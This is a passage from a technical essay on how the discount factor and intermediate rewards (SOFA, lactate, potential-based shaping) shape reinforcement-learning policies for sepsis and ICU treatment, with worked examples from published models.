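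4. Now keep the rewards fixed and let the transition probabilities vary freely. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, so a single policy can be best (unless treatments tie). As γ rises, more policies become best for at least some set of probabilities. Close to 1, there are at least $|A|^{|S|-2}$ of them, where $|A|$ is the number of treatments and $|S|$ the number of states. With 25 treatments and 750 states, this number has more than a thousand digits.
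5. The more policies there are to choose from, the more easily a chance pattern in a small data set makes a bad one look best. This is overfitting, and a lower guidance γ reduces it by leaving fewer candidates.

The result is an upper limit on the planning loss, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

$$\text{loss} \;\le\; \frac{\gamma_{eval}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{eval})(1-\gamma)}R_{max} \;+\; \frac{2R_{max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2|S||A||\Pi_\gamma|}{\delta}}$$

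Here $|\Pi_\gamma|$ is the number of candidate policies from step 4. The first term is the loss from planning with the wrong horizon, which falls to zero as γ approaches $\gamma_{eval}$. The second is the loss from having limited data, which grows with γ and shrinks with $n$. The total is therefore usually lowest at an intermediate γ, and this value rises as data accumulate.

Jiang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 randomly generated problems with 10 states and 2 actions. The best guidance γ was on average well below the evaluation γ of 0.99, and it rose as they increased the data from 5 to 50 short records. They also chose γ by cross-validation, planning on two thirds of the data and scoring the policy on the remaining third at the evaluation γ. This came close to the best fixed γ for every amount of data, although they warn that small validation sets give biased values.

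### Does the argument apply to survival rewards?

Much of this proof does not carry over to a model rewarded only for survival. If the evaluation γ is 1, the first term is infinite and the bound is useless. A better bound exists for stays that end within $T$ steps. If the reward is 1 for survival and 0 for death, discounting removes at most a share $1-\gamma^T$ of any policy's value, so the policy that is best at γ loses at most that share of the best attainable survival probability. Over 18 steps, this worst-case loss is large, at 17% for γ = 0.99 and 60% for γ = 0.95.

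Step 4 also fails, because a lower γ doesn't rule out any policy when the only reward is terminal. Any policy would be best at every γ above 0 if the treatments it selects always led to survival and all others led to death.

A lower γ can still help by giving less weight to long-range predictions, which are less reliable than short ones because they multiply many estimated probabilities. But it reduces that weight whether or not the predictions are correct, so it protects against overfitting and also penalizes slower treatments that save more patients.

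In neural network methods, lowering γ can also bias the value estimates. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, showed that for several temporal-difference methods, lowering γ is equivalent to adding a penalty to the error that training minimizes. These methods move each state's value towards the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe the effect as a penalty on the size of the values, which pulls them towards zero. If survival earns +100 and death −100, a value of zero means a 50% chance of survival. If survival earns 1 and death 0, it means certain death, and if the only reward is a penalty for death, it means certain survival. A designer who lowers γ for technical reasons has probably not chosen which of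 these the estimates are pulled towards.

Hu and colleagues tested lower discount factors in offline learning, mostly on simulated robots, and found that the effect depended on the data. In one walking task with 50 records of moderate quality, lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.95 reduced the score from 62.0 to 52.2, on a scale of roughly 0 to 100. After they added 100 fragments of random movement to the records, the same reduction in γ raised the score from 2.1 to 46.6.

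Hu and colleagues' maze tasks resemble survival more closely, because the reward depends on reaching a goal. Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.98 raised the score in the largest maze from 37.8 to 45.7 and made almost no difference in the smallest (87.4 against 86.7). According to the researchers, such rare rewards raise the best γ. Strengthening other safeguards also raised it. Sepsis models often have these safeguards already, for example the AI Clinician's exclusion of rare transitions, so a low γ adds less protection.

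### The same correction for every treatment

A single γ is a crude safeguard because it affects all states and treatments alike. *Comparison and Unification of Three Regularization Methods in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that planning with a discount factor of $(1-\varepsilon)\gamma$ selects the same policy as planning with γ in an altered model, where the patient jumps with probability ε to a state drawn uniformly at random. In *The Unintended Consequences of Discount Regularization*, Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues (2023) show that the jump need not be uniform, but its probabilities must be the same for every state and treatment.

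The random jump is a prior, an assumption that the designer mixes with the data. *Rethinking Discount Regularization* (Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2024) also interprets a lower γ this way. If the prior always makes up a share ε of the total, it is equivalent to adding $\varepsilon n/(1-\varepsilon)$ imaginary patients, where $n$ is the number of real ones. Discounting therefore adds fewer imaginary patients to treatments with less data. At ε = 0.01, a treatment with 5 recorded patients gets 0.05 imaginary patients, and a treatment with 5,000 gets 50. An ordinary prior would add the same number to both, and so would correct the estimate for the rare treatment more than the estimate for the common one.

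The proof of the equivalence relies on adding a constant to every reward without changing the best policy, which works only if all policies collect rewards for the same length of time. Hospital stays end at different times, so for the equivalence to hold, the random jump would have to apply after death too, and dead patients could return to intensive care.

### γ as the chance of another step

If a process stops with probability 1 − γ after each step, a reward $k$ steps away arrives with probability $\gamma^k$, so its expected value without discounting equals its discounted value in a process that never stops early. Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, list unknown termination times among the usual reasons for discounting. In a model without a death state, γ could roughly represent the risk of dying.

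Sepsis models such as the AI Clinician already include death as a state, and their transition probabilities include the risk of reaching it. Suppose a patient has a 2% risk of death in each of 18 four-hour steps and then leaves intensive care alive. The probability of survival is $0.98^{18}$, or 70%. With a reward of 1 for survival, 0 for death, and γ = 0.99, the value is $0.98^{18} \times 0.99^{18}$, or 0.58. If γ represents the chance of surviving each step, the model counts death twice, and the patient's effective risk per step is about 3% instead of 2%.

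γ also doesn't fit other reasons for a record to stop. A patient who moves to another hospital has an unknown outcome, but treating γ as a chance of stopping early gives that patient a value of 0. The meaning of 0 depends on how rewards are coded. With rewards of 1 for survival and 0 for death, γ = 0.99 adds a 1% risk of death at every step. With rewards of +100 and −100, it adds a 1% chance of an outcome halfway between survival and death. With only a penalty for death, it adds a 1% chance of an instant cure, which is why that coding favors delay.

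Hu and colleagues prove that when rewards are never negative, a lower γ is a form of pessimism, equivalent to planning for the worst among a set of possible models. In each model, every step carries a small probability of a jump to some other state, however bad. If survival earns 1 and death earns 0, the worst state is death, so discounting makes the policy more cautious. But the added risk is the same for safe and dangerous treatments, so the policy avoids long treatments more than risky ones. If the only reward is a penalty for death, discounting makes the model optimistic instead.

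### The γ for learning and the γ for judging

If the aim is survival, the evaluation γ is 1. The guidance γ is then a technical setting, and the designer can justify a lower value by showing that the resulting policy saves more patients when evaluated without discounting. Sun and Tang, for example, learned at 0.99 and evaluated at 1. Evaluating at the guidance γ cannot justify the lower value, because it gives credit for speed as well as survival.

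Even when the guidance γ is set separately from the evaluation γ, it can steer some patients away from treatments that work slowly. Patients whose best treatment is the same at both values are unaffected. Suppose survival earns a reward of 1 and death earns 0, and the faster option offers a 70% chance of survival. A treatment that takes one day longer must offer more than 74.4% to be preferred at γ = 0.99, and more than 95% at γ = 0.95.

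A lower γ can raise average survival while harming some patients. Suppose it reduces overfitting and raises survival by 2 percentage points for 90% of patients, but lowers it by 5 points for the other 10%, who need a slow treatment. Overall survival rises by 1.3 points, so cross-validation would select the lower γ. The harm would be visible only in a separate survival estimate for the patients who need the slow treatment.

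### No discount

With γ = 1 and rewards of 1 for survival and 0 for death, the best value of a state is the highest attainable probability of survival:

$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s'), \qquad V(\text{survival}) = 1,\quad V(\text{death}) = 0$$

*ICU-Sepsis* is a simulator of this kind, with 716 states and 25 treatments, built from the records of about 17,000 patients. It largely follows the AI Clinician's design but changes two settings. It raises γ from 0.99 to 1 so that survival takes priority over speed of treatment. It also allows a treatment in a state only if that treatment appears there at least 20 times in the records, up from 5. A variant used to examine the second change restores the old threshold but keeps γ at 1.

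| Policy | Survival, threshold 20 | Average length | Survival, threshold 5 | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random treatment | 78% | 9.5 steps | 74% | 12.6 steps |
| Doctors' estimated policy | 78% | 9.2 steps | 77% | 9.8 steps |
| Best policy in the model | 88% | 11.0 steps | 96% | 24.8 steps |

In the records, 77% of patients survived. At the higher threshold, random treatment does as well as the doctors because the simulator replaces any rarely used treatment with a random choice among the common ones. Even the random policy therefore gives only treatments that doctors often chose in the same state. The simulator's makers warn against drawing medical conclusions from it, so the 88% should be read as a benchmark score rather than a forecast.

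The variant shows the main danger of γ = 1. Its best policy saves 96% of simulated patients, which its developers consider unreasonably high, and takes 24.8 steps, or more than four days. They suspect that it exploits rare treatments that happened to precede good outcomes. When they disabled treatments at random, results varied more in the variant than in the standard version, as expected if they are right. Without a discount, a policy can take many doubtful steps without penalty. The higher threshold removed many of those steps directly, without making later survival worth less. The developers did not run the same comparison with γ = 0.99, so how much discounting would have helped is unknown.

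Learning at γ = 1 was also slow. Five standard algorithms needed between 105,000 and 387,000 simulated stays to converge, and their policies reached survival rates of 79% to 86%. Setting γ = 1 also gives two treatments with equal survival the same value, even if one takes a week longer. A designer who cares about the extra week can add a penalty for each day, which doctors can at least see.

### Finding states from which nobody recovers

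Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, use undiscounted values to find treatments to avoid instead of the best treatment. They define a dead-end as a state from which the patient will die whatever doctors do, and train two neural networks, both with γ = 1. One receives −1 for a death and 0 otherwise, and the other +1 for survival and 0 otherwise. Call their best values $Q_D$ and $Q_R$. Then

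$$-Q_D(s,a) = \text{lowest possible probability of death after treatment } a \text{ in state } s$$

and $1+Q_D(s,a)$ is the best remaining chance of survival. Fatemi and colleagues prove that a policy is safe, in their sense, if it never gives a treatment with a probability above this chance:

$$\pi(a \mid s) \le 1 + Q_D(s,a)$$

A policy may then choose a treatment at most 20% of the time if that treatment leads to a dead-end or immediate death 80% of the time. If every stay ends in survival or death, $Q_R$ equals $1+Q_D$ in theory, so the second network adds no new information. The second network is still useful because separately trained networks make different errors, so agreement between them helps confirm a suspected dead-end.

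The method depends on γ = 1 because $Q_D$ must equal −1 exactly when a treatment leads to certain death. With γ = 0.95, a certain death seven steps later would give $Q_D = -0.70$, as if the patient still had a 30% chance of survival.

In records of patients with sepsis, Fatemi and colleagues found that 12% of the treatments given to terminally ill patients reduced their chances of survival, some as early as 24 hours before death. The networks detected serious deterioration 4 to 8 hours before doctors intervened. The approach requires less from the data than a search for the best treatment, but it doesn't show which of the remaining treatments to give. The data also can't prove that a state is a true dead-end, because even if every recorded patient in that state died, an untried treatment might have saved some of them.

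### A discount that depends on the patient

The survival method replaces γ with $1-h(s,a)$, which is still a continuation probability but varies with the patient and treatment. Nanayakkara proves that learning converges if $h$ stays above some positive minimum in every state before release.

The drawback is that somebody must estimate $h$. In the sepsis data, only 0.07% of hourly states were death states, so Nanayakkara oversampled deaths to train the network. Unless the designer corrects for this afterwards, the network overestimates the risk. The training procedure also appears to bring back the double count, because it assigns a value of 0 to recorded deaths and also multiplies by $1-h$ at all other steps before release. A patient with a 90% chance of survival would then get a value near 0.81 rather than 0.9.

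The survival method separated dying patients from survivors better than a conventional model, but not because of discounting. The conventional model used a γ of 0.999 per hour, which reduces the final reward by only 2.4% over the last 24 hours. The survival method's policies also deserve caution because they recommended neither fluids nor vasopressors in 60% of states, whereas doctors gave neither in 28%. Gottesman and colleagues found that a standard algorithm also tended towards minimal treatment.

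### Average reward in mobile health

Some treatment has no natural end. A phone app that encourages an inactive person to walk may send prompts for years, and its designer may want every day to count equally. The usual undiscounted goal for such a problem is the average reward per step:

$$\bar r^{\,\pi} = \lim_{T \to \infty} \frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t\right]$$

Maximizing average reward per step avoids infinite sums without favoring earlier rewards over later ones. But a single death or recovery has no effect on an average over infinitely many steps. If a hospital treats one patient after another, the average becomes survival per step of stay. A treatment with 80% survival after 18 steps then scores 0.04, and one with 75% survival after 3 steps scores 0.25, which is a stronger preference for speed than γ = 0.95 produces. Average reward therefore suits repeated behavior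 better than survival.

Users of such an app also discount future rewards. In *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions*, Moore, Nofshin and colleagues (2025) study programs that nudge people towards a goal. They point out that people tend to discount hyperbolically, steeply over short delays and more gently over long ones, but that models of human behaviour usually assume a fixed γ for mathematical convenience. A designer may therefore need two discount functions, one to predict what the user will do and another to define the app's objective.

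### Other discount curves and several horizons

Moghimi and colleagues allow any weights $d_t$ that start at 1 and never increase:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} d_t\, r_{t+1}$$

A designer could give every reward in a 72-hour window full weight, or use a hyperbolic curve such as $d_t = 1/(1+t)$. With that curve, the first step of delay halves a reward's weight, but the tenth step removes only 9% of the remaining weight.

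Unless the ratio between successive weights is constant, the best policy must depend on time as well as on the patient's state, so two patients in the same state can get different treatments only because one is on the first day and the other on the third. Moghimi and colleagues' exact method also needs a known, finite number of steps. A fixed observation window meets this requirement, but a stay in intensive care doesn't, because its length isn't known in advance. Their tests used small simulated problems, a wealth management task and Atari games, not patients.

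Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026), in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, avoid choosing a single γ. They learn separate values $Q_i$ for several discount factors and combine them with weights that depend on the state:

$$Q_{mix}(s,a) = \sum_i w_i(s)\,Q_i(s,a)$$

One example shows why a single discount factor, γ, can be hard to choose. A program can take a reward of 10 now, or wait one step for 50 and then lose 50 a step later. It should wait only if γ is between about 0.28 and 0.72, so as γ rises from 0 to 1, the best choice changes from taking the 10 to waiting, then back to taking the 10.

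In three successive grid-world tasks, the mixture performed about as well as the best single discount factors, but the results depended somewhat on the random seed. In five runs of the third task, the mixture gave more weight to discount factors that had performed worse on their own. The program also learned by trying actions, which offline medical models cannot do. Another difficulty in using the method for patients is that the weights $w_i(s)$ would let the tradeoff between speed and survival vary with a patient's state without anyone having set it.

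## What changes when the model is also rewarded for better physiology?

In *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment* (2017), Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues trained a neural network on the records of patients with sepsis using only a terminal reward, +15 for survival and −15 for death. The 17,898 patients spent about 58 hours in intensive care on average, or 14 four-hour steps, and 13% died, so fewer than one step in 100 ended in a death. Raghu and colleagues noted that training can be slow when rewards are this sparse. The outcome can also be a misleading signal because, according to *medR*, a robust patient may survive poor treatment and a very sick one may die despite good treatment.

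Intermediate rewards make the signal less sparse and help with off-policy evaluation. Gottesman and colleagues explain that a terminal reward is informative only if the doctors' choices match the policy being evaluated throughout a record, whereas a reward at each step gives some information even if only the first few choices match. But the model then maximizes a mixture of survival and physiology, and the constants in the reward, together with γ, determine how much of one it gives up for the other.

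### The SOFA and lactate reward

In a second article on the same patients, Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, kept the terminal rewards of +15 and −15 and added a reward for each step before the last. If $S_t$ is the SOFA score and $L_t$ the lactate level at step $t$, this reward is

$$r_t = C_0\,\mathbb{1}[S_{t+1}=S_t>0] \;+\; C_1\,(S_{t+1}-S_t) \;+\; C_2\tanh(L_{t+1}-L_t)$$

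with $C_0 = -0.025$, $C_1 = -0.125$ and $C_2 = -2$. The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, so the first term is a small penalty when the SOFA score stays at the same level above zero. The other two terms penalize increases in SOFA and lactate and reward decreases. The function tanh levels off at −1 and 1, which limits the lactate term to 2 points per step.

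The rewards for survival and death differ by 30 points, so without discounting, one percentage point of survival probability is worth 0.3 points. The last column of the table uses this rate to convert each reward into percentage points of survival, with lactate measured in millimoles per litre.

| Change over one step | Reward | Equivalent in survival at γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| SOFA unchanged, above 0 | −0.025 | −0.08 percentage points |
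| SOFA falls by 1 | +0.125 | 0.4 percentage points |
| Lactate falls by 0.5 | +0.92 | 3.1 percentage points |
| Lactate falls by 1 | +1.52 | 5.1 percentage points |
| Lactate falls by 4 | +2.00 | 6.7 percentage points |

Lactate dominates this reward. A fall of 1 millimole per litre adds as much reward as a fall of 12 SOFA points, which is half the scale. Raghu and colleagues tried several sets of constants and chose theirs to keep the intermediate rewards from outweighing the terminal one. They added the cap because the largest changes in lactate were far bigger than the average change.

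The reward is capped at each step but not over the whole stay, so a gradual improvement is rewarded more than a sudden one of the same size. If lactate falls from 6 to 2 in a single step, the reward is 2.0. If it takes four steps, falling by 1 each time, the total is 6.1. The difference of 4.1 is equivalent to 13.6 percentage points of survival, even though lactate ends at the same level in both cases. For the same reason, a patient whose lactate jumps from 2 to 6 in one step and then falls by 1 in each of the next four receives a net reward of 4.1 despite ending where they started.

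This formula is still in use. *medDreamer* (2025) has the same terms with weights set by clinicians, and Tan and colleagues include a SOFA and lactate reward among the common designs they use for comparison. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) reuses the 2017 constants and adds a penalty of 10 for violating sepsis guidelines, which is a third of the difference between the rewards for survival and death. It then limits the total to the equivalent of −20 to +20. A death combined with a guideline violation already comes to −25, so moderate worsening or improvement along the way no longer changes the total for such a patient.

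### Rewarding a lower predicted risk of death

Instead of choosing weights for individual measurements, a designer can train a second model to predict death and reward a fall in the predicted risk. Peng, Ding and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Sepsis Treatment Strategies by Combining Deep and Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning*, did this for 15,415 patients with sepsis. If $q$ is the predicted probability of death at the current step and $q'$ the prediction one step later, the reward is the fall in the log-odds of death:

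$$r = \log\frac{q}{1-q} - \log\frac{q'}{1-q'}$$

The formula in the article has an extra factor of $q'$, which contradicts the text and looks like a misprint. The rewards ranged from −3 to 3. Peng and colleagues used log-odds because the predicted probabilities varied over a fairly small range.

However, a reward based on log-odds does not weight lives equally. Reducing a patient's risk of death from 2% to 1% earns a reward of 0.70, while reducing it from 50% to 40% earns only 0.41, although the second reduction saves ten times as many lives per hundred patients. Training on this reward can therefore favor small reductions in risk for patients who are already fairly safe.

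There was no terminal reward, so actual survival affected the policy only through the predictor, which classified 73% of test cases correctly. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their policy was trained to accumulate low risk rather than to maximize survival itself, and explain that they could not reliably evaluate policies on survival. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* raises another problem. The predictor learned from patients who received their doctors' usual treatment, and a new policy may change how likely death is after the same observations.

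### How much survival is one SOFA point worth?

The trade-off rate is the loss in survival probability that a model accepts for one unit of physiological improvement. It is easiest to calculate for the brain-injury model of Zhang and colleagues, whose reward has only two parts. The terminal reward is +50 for survival at 28 days and −50 for death. At every earlier step the reward is

$$r_t = -0.3\,(S_{t+1}-S_t)$$

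so each point by which the SOFA score falls earns 0.3. Suppose the score falls by one point now and stays one point lower until the outcome arrives $N$ steps later. The improvement is worth 0.3, and the whole difference between survival and death is worth $100\gamma^N$, so

$$\text{trade-off rate} = \frac{0.3}{100\,\gamma^{N}}$$

With two-hour steps over 72 hours, $N$ is at most 36. The last column of the table shows a hypothetical record of one week.

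| γ | Outcome 36 steps (72 hours) ahead | Outcome 84 steps (7 days) ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 percentage points | 0.3 percentage points |
| 0.99 | 0.43 percentage points | 0.70 percentage points |
| 0.95 | 1.9 percentage points | 22 percentage points |
| 0.9 | 13 percentage points | more than 100 |

At γ = 0.9 and 84 steps, one SOFA point is worth 21 times the difference between certain survival and certain death, so no gain in survival could make up for a score one point higher. The reward constants are the same in every row, so a designer who checks only that 0.3 is small next to 50 misses most of the effect of discounting.

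With Zhang and colleagues' γ of 0.99, the rate is modest only because the reward for the 28-day outcome is given at the end of the 72-hour record. If it were given on day 28, it would be 336 steps away, and one point would be worth 8.8 percentage points of survival.

Setting γ = 1 in the same calculation allows a comparison with other models. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to choose daily doses of glucocorticoids, which are steroids that reduce inflammation. The reward is 1 if the patient survives and −1 if the patient dies. One version of the reward also adds 0.025 for each point the SOFA score improves, up to 0.1 per day, and a smaller term for blood sugar.

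| Model | Difference between survival and death | Reward for one SOFA point | Trade-off rate at γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature and blood pressure in brain injury | 100 | 0.3 | 0.3 percentage points |
| Fluids and vasopressors in sepsis (2017) | 30 | 0.125 | 0.4 percentage points |
| Glucocorticoids in sepsis | 2 | 0.025 | 1.25 percentage points |

A one-point improvement in SOFA therefore offsets about four times as large a loss in survival in the glucocorticoid model as in the brain-injury model. Blood sugar matters even more in the glucocorticoid model. Glucocorticoids tend to raise it, and if a dose leaves a patient's level at 280 instead of 180 milligrams per decilitre, the penalty of 0.05 cancels a gain of 2.5 percentage points in survival. The article limits intermediate rewards to stop them from overriding the outcome, but does not derive the limits from a trade-off that doctors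 would accept.

### What the brain-injury results show

Rewarding both survival and physiology also makes reported values harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues trained their model on four fifths of 2,745 patients and estimated its return on the rest at 29.0, compared with 27.1 for the doctors. They converted these returns into survival rates of 88.0% and 81.1%. But survival and death are 100 points apart on their scale, and the outcome is discounted over at most 36 steps, so a gain of 1.9 corresponds to at most 2.7 percentage points of survival if SOFA scores stay the same. In an older version of the database, they converted a return of 27.5 into a survival rate of 87.6%, though it is only 0.4 above the 27.1 they converted into 81.1% for the doctors. Most of the reported benefit seems to come from the conversion, which grouped patients by estimated return.

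The policy's recommendations also varied little from patient to patient. By the article's counts, about 95% of them were for a mean arterial pressure between 87.5 and 95 mmHg, compared with 16% of the doctors' decisions.

For the glucocorticoid model, the reported returns are higher than the reward function can produce. The doctors' treatment has an estimated return of 1.84 in the main database, where 39% of patients died. With a terminal reward of 1 for survival and −1 for death, the average terminal reward is about 0.23. Earning the maximum intermediate reward on all seven days would add 1.05, for a total of about 1.3. The evaluation method therefore overestimated the doctors' return by at least 0.5, far more than the 0.10 difference between the doctors' and the model's estimated returns.

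### A reward that leaves the best policy unchanged

Badly designed intermediate rewards are an old problem in reinforcement learning. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describes a 1998 experiment in which a program was learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. It was rewarded for riding towards the goal but not penalized for riding away, so it rode in circles around the starting point. The model earns a reward in the same way from the patient whose lactate jumps and then slowly recovers.

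Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of intermediate reward that rules this out. The designer picks any function $\Phi(s)$ of the patient's state, called the potential, which should be higher for better states. The intermediate reward is the discounted potential of the next state minus the potential of the present one:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

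Adding $F$ to the original reward is called potential-based shaping. The theorem states that the same policies are best with and without it. The proof takes a record with states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_N$ and adds up the shaping rewards:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

In this telescoping sum, every potential between the first and last states appears twice, once as $+\gamma^t\Phi(s_t)$ from the step into the state and once as $-\gamma^t\Phi(s_t)$ from the step out of it, and the two terms cancel. Treatment cannot change $\Phi(s_0)$, because the patient is already in that state at the first decision. If $\Phi(s_N)$ is zero, all policies therefore gain or lose the same amount from a given starting state, and their ranking stays the same.

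Without the condition $\Phi(s_N)=0$, shaping can change which policy is best. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two possible endings, one with a reward of 100 and the other with no reward. If their potentials are 10 and 1,000, the last step earns $100+10\gamma$ for the first ending and $1{,}000\gamma$ for the second, so the best policy chooses the ending with no reward whenever $\gamma$ is above about 0.10. The potential must therefore be zero wherever a record stops, including at a fixed time limit. In a model with a 72-hour window, it must be zero at hour 72 even for patients still in intensive care.

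Suppose the potential is −0.3 times the SOFA score, γ is 0.9, and a patient's scores are 8, 10 and 6 before the record ends.

| Step | Potential before | Potential after | Shaping reward | Discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.4 | −3.0 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| 1 | −3.0 | −1.8 | 1.38 | 1.24 |
| 2 | −1.8 | 0 | 1.80 | 1.46 |

The discounted rewards add up to 2.4, which is 0.3 times the initial score of 8, and any other course from the same start would give the same total. If a patient dies with a score of 15, the final shaping reward is +4.5. This only balances the rewards and penalties from earlier steps, so it is not a bonus for a death with severe organ failure.

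Shaping can speed up learning without changing the goal. It lowers the best value of each state by exactly that state's potential. If the potential equals the best value, nothing is left to learn, so a good potential approximates the best value. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* suggests using an estimate of the risk of death as the potential. Peng and colleagues built a predictor that could serve this purpose if the designer added a survival reward, the missing γ and a final potential of zero. However, the guarantee applies to the best policy, and a neural network trained on limited data may still learn different treatments with and without shaping.

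Ng and colleagues also proved that if the designer doesn't know the transition probabilities, any other form of added reward may change the best policy.

### What a plain score difference rewards

Most medical rewards use a plain difference between scores, without γ. Such a reward looks like potential-based shaping, and at γ = 1 it adds up to the initial score minus the final one. Below 1, more is left over. Let β be the reward per point (0.3 in the brain-injury model). The discounted sum of the differences is

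$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t\,\beta\,(S_t-S_{t+1}) = \beta\Big[S_0 \;-\; \gamma^{N-1}S_N \;-\; (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{N-1}\gamma^{t-1}S_t\Big]$$

The last term comes from the scores between the two ends. The score at each such step $t$ enters twice, with a weight of $-\gamma^{t-1}$ as the result of one step and $+\gamma^t$ as the start of the next. These weights add up to $-(1-\gamma)\gamma^{t-1}$, whereas in potential-based shaping the two weights cancel.

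This term penalizes every point of organ failure along the way, and penalizes early points most. The weights on the scores after the initial one add up to 1, so the total reward is β times the drop from the initial score to a weighted average of all later scores. At γ = 1, the final score has all the weight. With 36 steps, it has 70% of the weight at γ = 0.99 and only 2.5% at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.9, the average depends almost entirely on the patient's scores during the first day or so.

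A low γ thus rewards improvements that don't last. Suppose a treatment lowers the SOFA score by 4 points for 24 hours, and the score then returns to its old level. In the brain-injury model, this earns a reward of 1.2 at first and a penalty of 1.2 twelve steps later, for a net reward of $1.2\,(1-\gamma^{12})$. The last column compares this net reward with an outcome 36 steps ahead.

| γ | Net reward for one better day | Equivalent in survival |
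|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.14 | 0.2 percentage points |
| 0.9 | 0.86 | 38 percentage points |

At γ = 0.9, the best policy would give up 38 percentage points of survival for one day of better scores. A designer might reasonably value a day with less organ failure for its own sake, but should then set that value explicitly in the reward instead of deriving it from $1-\gamma$.

Rewarding the plain difference in scores also keeps the final score in the return, even at γ = 1. This may be deliberate, because a survivor with working kidneys is better off than one on dialysis. Evidence from trials is needed to determine whether a better score at the end of a record predicts longer survival.

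*medR* uses potential differences with γ as the reward itself instead of adding them to a survival reward. Its designers argue that leaving the best policy unchanged is useful only if mortality already defines good treatment. Apart from a penalty for treatment intensity, a policy can then influence the return only through $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$, the discounted potential at the end of the record. If that were zero, as the theorem requires, physiology would no longer affect the choice of policy, and the best policy would be to treat as little as possible. With a nonzero final potential, a patient who dies and one who goes home count the same if their last measurements and treatment were the same. Survival influences the policy only indirectly, because the designers used it to choose among candidate reward functions.

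The same study warns of the opposite design, which gives a bonus for each step with acceptable measurements, such as a reward of 1 whenever mean blood pressure is between 70 and 80. These bonuses add up for as long as the patient stays, so a policy can do well by keeping the patient stable without recovery. *medR* discourages this by shrinking the potential over time, so that a good final condition is worth more in a short record.

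### When treatment makes the sickest patients look worse

This arithmetic assumes that the records correctly show how a treatment changes the score. They may not, because doctors treat sicker patients more aggressively, a problem called confounding by severity. This confounding helped lead Gottesman and colleagues' policy to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients, even though its reward depended only on survival. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* applies the same explanation to rewards that penalize high SOFA scores. In the records, aggressive treatment usually coincides with high scores and therefore with penalties.

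Suppose a reward deducts 0.3 per SOFA point at every step. Patients with a score of 14 lose 4.2 per step, and nearly all of them received high doses. The untreated patients in the records are mostly mild cases with a score of about 4, who lose 1.2 per step. A neural network estimating the result of no treatment at a score of 14 may extrapolate from these mild cases and rank no treatment first.

The 2017 sepsis reward is less exposed to this error than its description suggests. The formula deducts the same 0.025 whether the SOFA score stays at 3 or at 20, although Raghu and colleagues write that it penalizes high scores. Most of the SOFA reward depends on changes in the score, which can also be confounded. In the following invented example, the model assigns 200 patients to the same state, although half of them are getting worse in a way that the doctors notice but that is missing from the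 data.

| Patients | SOFA change with vasopressor | SOFA change without | Number given vasopressor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 getting worse | +2 | +4 | 90 |
| 100 stable | −1 | −1 | 10 |

The vasopressor helps the first group and makes no difference to the second, yet the average score rises by 1.7 points among treated patients and falls by 0.5 among untreated ones. With a reward of 0.3 for each point the score falls, and an equal penalty for each point it rises, treatment appears to yield −0.51 and no treatment +0.15. The model therefore learns to withhold a drug that harms nobody in the example. Recording the missing sign of deterioration would correct the comparison, but Gottesman and colleagues stress that no statistical test can show that the data contain every such factor.

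Apart from confounding, vasopressors raise the SOFA score directly. A patient with a mean arterial pressure below 70 mmHg gets one point for circulation, and a patient on norepinephrine gets three or four, so starting the drug can add two or three points at once.

The policy of Raghu and colleagues differed from the doctors' treatment in patients with SOFA scores above 15, and mortality in this group was not lowest when the doctors' doses matched the policy's. They attributed this to the small number of such patients and advised against relying on the model for them. Their results cannot separate the effect of scarce data from that of the reward. Doing so would require comparing policies trained on the same records with different rewards.

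A model for ordering blood tests shows the confounding more clearly, because a test cannot affect the SOFA score by itself. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* describes such a model, whose rewards included a penalty for rising SOFA scores. Doctors order more tests for severely ill patients, whose scores often remain high, so the reward wrongly penalizes frequent testing of the patients who need it most. A model that chooses which tests to order may also learn to avoid those likely to show that a patient is getting worse. Any reward based on lactate carries this risk, because an unmeasured rise incurs no penalty.

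Potential-based shaping avoids the part of the bias that comes from the score. The telescoping sum holds for any transition probabilities, even those estimated wrongly from confounded records. In the example with 200 patients, later shaping rewards would fully cancel the penalty for a rising score by the end of the record. Only the survival reward would then decide which treatment ranks first, but confounding by severity affects that reward too.

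## Does short-term physiological improvement predict survival?

With potential-based shaping, a badly chosen measurement cannot change which policy is best. Most medical rewards lack this guarantee, so a designer who rewards lower lactate or a better SOFA score needs evidence that treatments which improve the measurement also save lives.

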